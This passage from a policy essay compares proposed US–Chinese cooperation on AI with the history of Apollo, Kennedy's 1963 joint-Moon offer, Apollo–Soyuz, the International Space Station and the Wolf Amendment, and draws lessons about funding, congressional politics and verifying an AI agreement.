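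The third row probably understates Apollo a little, because its share of NASA's budget was likely above average in the peak year. The companies are still ahead of Apollo on every measure. If an American president announced an "Apollo programme for AI", the government would therefore be joining an effort already larger than Apollo, and would not be its main funder.

Private money can stop more suddenly than a government programme, however. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) cites a Reuters analysis of the same four companies plus Oracle, which made capital investments of $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but generated only $542.9 billion in cash from their businesses. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52% of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big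 AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Yet the same bank thinks capital spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets. With such mixed evidence, it would be rash to plan on either a crash or another boom.

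### What public money could add

More money might not buy much more computing power. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports, and Meta raised its spending forecast partly because it expected to pay more for components. If suppliers are already struggling to keep up, a large government order would mostly raise prices or delay other customers' orders.

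A government could do more by promising to buy things that nobody else wants. In the early 1960s the Apollo guidance computer and Minuteman missile programmes gave the makers of integrated circuits their first large orders, well before the chips were cheap enough for ordinary business. Companies now have little reason to develop hardware for verifying an AI agreement, because no cloud customer will pay extra for a chip that reports to foreign inspectors. A guaranteed order from the American and Chinese governments could give them a reason, for a tiny fraction of what the companies spend on data centres.

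Governments also control things that companies can't buy. New data centres need electricity, and officials decide where power lines and power stations may go. Offering cheap or fast power without conditions would speed up the race, but a government could offer it only to sites that accept inspections. Similarly, a company can hire guards and engineers for security, but it can't run a counterintelligence service, and it will probably need a government's help if a foreign state is determined to steal its model weights.

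The largest difference between Apollo and AI development is the government's authority over the companies involved. NASA could tell its contractors what to build because it was the only customer for a Moon rocket. AI developers have millions of other customers and many investors, so a government contract gives Washington much less control over them. Government money matters least for the joint US–Chinese laboratory, which would need the two governments mainly for permission.

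### Kennedy's offer

On 20 September 1963, John F. Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, which would have made Apollo a joint project. The proposal surprised almost everyone because two months earlier he had told reporters that the point of a Moon flight was to show "the capacity to dominate space". *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the first joint flight, includes both statements.

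Kennedy had been interested in cooperating with the Soviets in space for some time. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* notes that he twice raised cooperation with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, shortly after asking Congress for a Moon landing. He then pressed his officials to pursue it. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 129*, a White House order signed by his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, called for "prompt and energetic follow-up" of one of his messages to Khrushchev. Two days before the UN speech, Bundy told Kennedy that he had to choose between using the Soviet programme to spur on the American one and cooperating, in which case "the pressure comes off".

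Accounts differ on why Kennedy made the offer when he did. Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, thought in 1964 that Apollo's budget and schedule problems might have made a partner attractive. The historian Giles Alston later pointed out that Kennedy had not consulted Congress before the speech, though a president worried about Apollo's funding would almost certainly have done so. John Logsdon sees the offer as the next step after the test ban in a strategy that grew out of the Cuban missile crisis. Alston and Logsdon seem closer to being right, since Kennedy had wanted to cooperate before Apollo ran into trouble.

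Engineers were much less keen. Robert Gilruth, who ran the centre that managed Apollo's spacecraft, said that he trembled "at the thought of the integration problems", because NASA had enough difficulty connecting rockets and spacecraft from American contractors. Arthur Schlesinger, the aide who wrote the idea into the speech, expected a joint flight to save both countries a substantial sum, but Frye thought that truly combining the hardware would cost more and delay the landing well into the 1970s. Supporters of a joint AI laboratory should probably budget on the assumption that collaboration will raise costs.

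### Moscow's silence

The first Soviet reaction was friendly. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called the speech "very good" the day it was given, according to *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963). After that, the Soviet government made no official comment, and its press virtually ignored the proposal.

Khrushchev's view of Kennedy's plan is hard to establish because most of the evidence comes from his son Sergei. Sergei wrote that his father was generally receptive but lost interest after Kennedy's death because he had no personal relationship with Lyndon Johnson. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the Soviet Union's long-range missiles, were firmly opposed. Sergei's memoir is weak evidence that Kennedy's plan could have worked, but the military's opposition is easy to believe, because Soviet rocket engineers worked on both missiles and spacecraft and an American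 visitor would have learned about both.

The Soviet Union decided to race only in August 1964, when it approved its own programme to land cosmonauts on the Moon. Kennedy had committed the United States more than three years earlier. When reporters asked him in July 1963 about signs that Moscow had dropped out, he replied that this "might be wrong a year from now", and the Soviet decision came about a year later. Apollo's progress may have persuaded the Soviet Union to start, much as Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of an AI race could push China into joining one.

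Kennedy persisted despite the silence. On 12 November he signed an order making James Webb, the head of NASA, responsible for developing proposals for cooperation with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings. The JFK Library's file *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters* contains both the order and NASA's reply. Kennedy died ten days later, and Webb sent the finished report to Johnson with a warning that space technology was closely related to military technology and partly interchangeable with it. Johnson called the report's approach "reasonable and persuasive" (*Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters*, 1964), but Congress had already acted.

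### How Congress closed the door

Members of Congress who had defended Apollo as a race felt that Kennedy had undercut them. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on manned spaceflight, wrote to ask whether the United States had given up its goal of landing by 1970. The White House sent him a reassuring reply, and he told his staff that he would "just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas".

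The damage extended to NASA's budget. Kennedy had asked for $5.7 billion, and a House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting that to $4.2 billion. NASA eventually got $5.2 billion. Within three days of the speech, Kennedy retreated, writing to a leading congressman that the wish to cooperate was a reason for "moving ahead" with Apollo rather than slowing down.

In December Congress added a clause to NASA's funding law that barred the agency from spending money on a Moon landing "carried out jointly by the United States and any other country" unless Congress consented. The ban would also have applied to a joint landing with Britain. Johnson called the clause unnecessary and undesirable, but similar language appeared in the funding laws for fiscal years 1964 to 1966.

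A president can therefore offer a rival a joint project in a speech, but Congress can block it with one sentence of law. Webb did not object to the offer but rightly worried that nobody had told Congress about it. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi just as casually, and the members of Congress who might object will write the budget of any American agency that has to carry them out.

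Kennedy's assassination made Apollo's funding much safer, because few politicians wanted to cut a program that had become a memorial to him. His death did not protect the joint flight in the same way.

### Apollo–Soyuz

NASA tried again to work with the Soviet Union when the race to the Moon was nearly over. *The Partnership* recounts that Thomas Paine, who took charge of the agency in March 1969, began his approaches two months before the first landing. He still expected the two countries to compete, but in a more open and friendly way. On 24 May 1972, in Moscow, Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement on space that included a joint flight in 1975. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I there two days later, so the flight was part of a wider easing of tension and did not cause it.

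On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz. Over about two days, three astronauts and two cosmonauts visited each other's ships, shared meals and did some modest experiments. The United States spent roughly $250 million on the project, about 1% of what Apollo had cost. That figure slightly understates the cost, because the project used a rocket and a spacecraft left over from the Moon programme.

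The engineering was more interesting than the experiments. Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz used roughly ordinary air at sea-level pressure. Anyone who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked decompression sickness. NASA therefore built a small connecting module that worked as an airlock, and the Soviet side lowered the pressure in Soyuz for the flight. Engineers from the two countries also designed a new docking mechanism together. Earlier designs had a probe on one ship and a socket on the other, but the new one had two similar halves, and either ship could take the active role. Each country built its own half to the shared design.

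This let the two sides work together without showing each other everything. They had to agree on dimensions, forces, radio signals and emergency procedures, but neither had to explain how it built its rockets. NASA pressed for some information that Moscow would normally have kept secret, including what had gone wrong on Soyuz 11, and Soviet engineers provided it. The three-man crew of Soyuz 11 had died in 1971 when their cabin lost its air. Astronauts and cosmonauts trained in each other's countries, and the American crew saw the launch site in Kazakhstan.

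The closest equivalent in AI would be a shared interface, such as a common format for incident reports or a common test for measuring a training run. Bucknall and colleagues also rate written protocols as the safest area for rivals to work on together. A joint laboratory would be more like building one spacecraft together, which Gilruth feared.

Apollo–Soyuz had no sequel for 20 years. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed docking the space shuttle with a Soviet station but dropped the idea as relations got worse. In 1982 Ronald Reagan let the space agreement lapse in protest at martial law in Poland. The next docking between an American and a Russian spacecraft took place in 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

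### The International Space Station

The International Space Station has lasted far longer, with crews living on it continuously since November 2000. Fifteen governments signed its present agreement in 1998: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states. Together they have spent well over $100 billion.

The International Space Station began as an American project with allies. In 1984 Reagan told NASA to build a space station and invited friendly countries to take part. The Defense Department said it had no need for a station with a crew, so NASA planned it on civil and commercial grounds alone. Russia joined only in 1993, when its own programme was desperately short of money. The United States paid the Russian space agency hundreds of millions of dollars, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from looking for work in countries that wanted missiles.

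Russia's entry seems to have helped the space station in Congress. In June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. A year later, after Russia had joined, a similar attempt failed by more than 100 votes. NASA had also redesigned the station and lobbied hard in the meantime, so Russia's entry was not the only reason for the wider margin. But voting to cancel the station now also meant voting against a foreign policy of cooperation with Russia.

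Mutual dependence then made it hard for anyone to leave. The Russian part of the station provides most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, and the American part provides most of the electricity. After the United States retired its space shuttles in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian Soyuz spacecraft for nine years. The partnership carried on after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, when most other cooperation between Russia and the West collapsed.

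MacAskill's plan would split the model weights among several governments to create the same kind of dependence. But weights can be copied, whereas Russia could not have removed its part of the station without leaving both sides with an incomplete one.

The station also shows how much starting conditions matter. Russia in 1993 was poor, had just lost its empire and was on unusually good terms with Washington, and none of this is true of China today. Russia accepted American leadership of the station, much as America's partners had in Intelsat, but China would probably refuse it in an AI project.

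### The Wolf Amendment

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station, and American law now makes it very hard for NASA to work with China. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, had a clause added to NASA's funding law that forbids the agency to spend money on *bilateral* work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress has authorised it. Later versions also allow an exception if NASA certifies in advance that the work will not pass on sensitive technology. Wolf's reasons were Chinese spying and human rights. Congress has kept renewing the clause since he left in 2015.

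Congress restricts NASA's bilateral work with China but lets the agency take part in multilateral conferences and projects that include China. This is roughly the reverse of Trump's approach to AI.

The restriction also applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helps set AI policy. In 2011 the office spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials, and Congress's auditors concluded that it had broken the law. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress can't prevent the president from conducting diplomacy. The episode suggests that a dialogue on AI could quickly become a legal dispute, even over a trivial sum. The restriction doesn't cover the Treasury, which leads the current talks, but Congress could extend it to the Treasury or the Commerce Department in the next budget.

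The ban has not held China back as much as hoped. China launched the first module of its own space station in 2021 and finished the station in 2022. Its government had approved the station before Wolf's clause became law, although some critics say that exclusion drove China to build it. The ban clearly left American engineers with far fewer chances after 2011 to learn how their Chinese counterparts worked. They would want that kind of knowledge if they ever had to verify an AI agreement.

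### What carries over to AI

Anyone could check whether Apollo had met its goal of having people walk on the Moon by the end of the decade. "Safe AI" has no comparable test, so a government could claim to have achieved it whenever that was convenient. A programme to make an AI agreement verifiable could set a goal that can be checked. For example, the American and Chinese governments might aim for engineers from both countries to measure the same training run by 2029 and get the same answer without seeing the code.

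The effects of deadlines are more mixed. Kennedy's deadline forced NASA to make decisions and gave Congress a reason to keep paying. It also encouraged haste, and in January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in a badly designed capsule. NASA then flew no crews for 21 months and still met the deadline. A deadline for building superintelligence would create the same pressure with much more at stake. Rushing the development of a chip-counting device would mostly risk having to build it again.

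Funding for verification would have to arrive early, as Apollo's did. Dreier contrasts Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, which received about the same amount each year regardless of the problems its engineers faced and has taken much longer. Scher and Thiergart's more ambitious devices need years of development, so funding that started only after a treaty was signed would come too late. If the two governments spent 1% of what the four companies are investing this year, the same percentage that was enough for Apollo–Soyuz, they would have over $7 billion.

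Commitments also have to survive shifts in domestic political support. Apollo survived because of Kennedy's assassination and the many jobs the program supported, while the space station survived because its partners could not easily do without each other. An AI agreement could copy only the space station's protection, mutual dependence. Involving Congress from the start would help, and so might including allies whose objections would make it harder for a later president to withdraw.

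The comparison is weakest on military power. Landing on the Moon brought prestige, and the technology behind it had some military value, but the Soviet Union was no easier to attack after July 1969 than before. It could lose the race, play down its part in it and remain a superpower. Even so, its missile forces opposed a joint flight, and Webb worried about sharing technology. Armed forces would object far more strongly to sharing advanced AI.

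The timing of cooperation in space is also discouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union flew together only after the United States had won the race to the Moon, and Russia joined the International Space Station only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Waiting did little harm, because losing the Moon race had not hurt the Soviet Union much. If advanced AI gives its first owner a decisive advantage, the loser will have nothing left to bargain with by the time the winner feels secure enough to cooperate.
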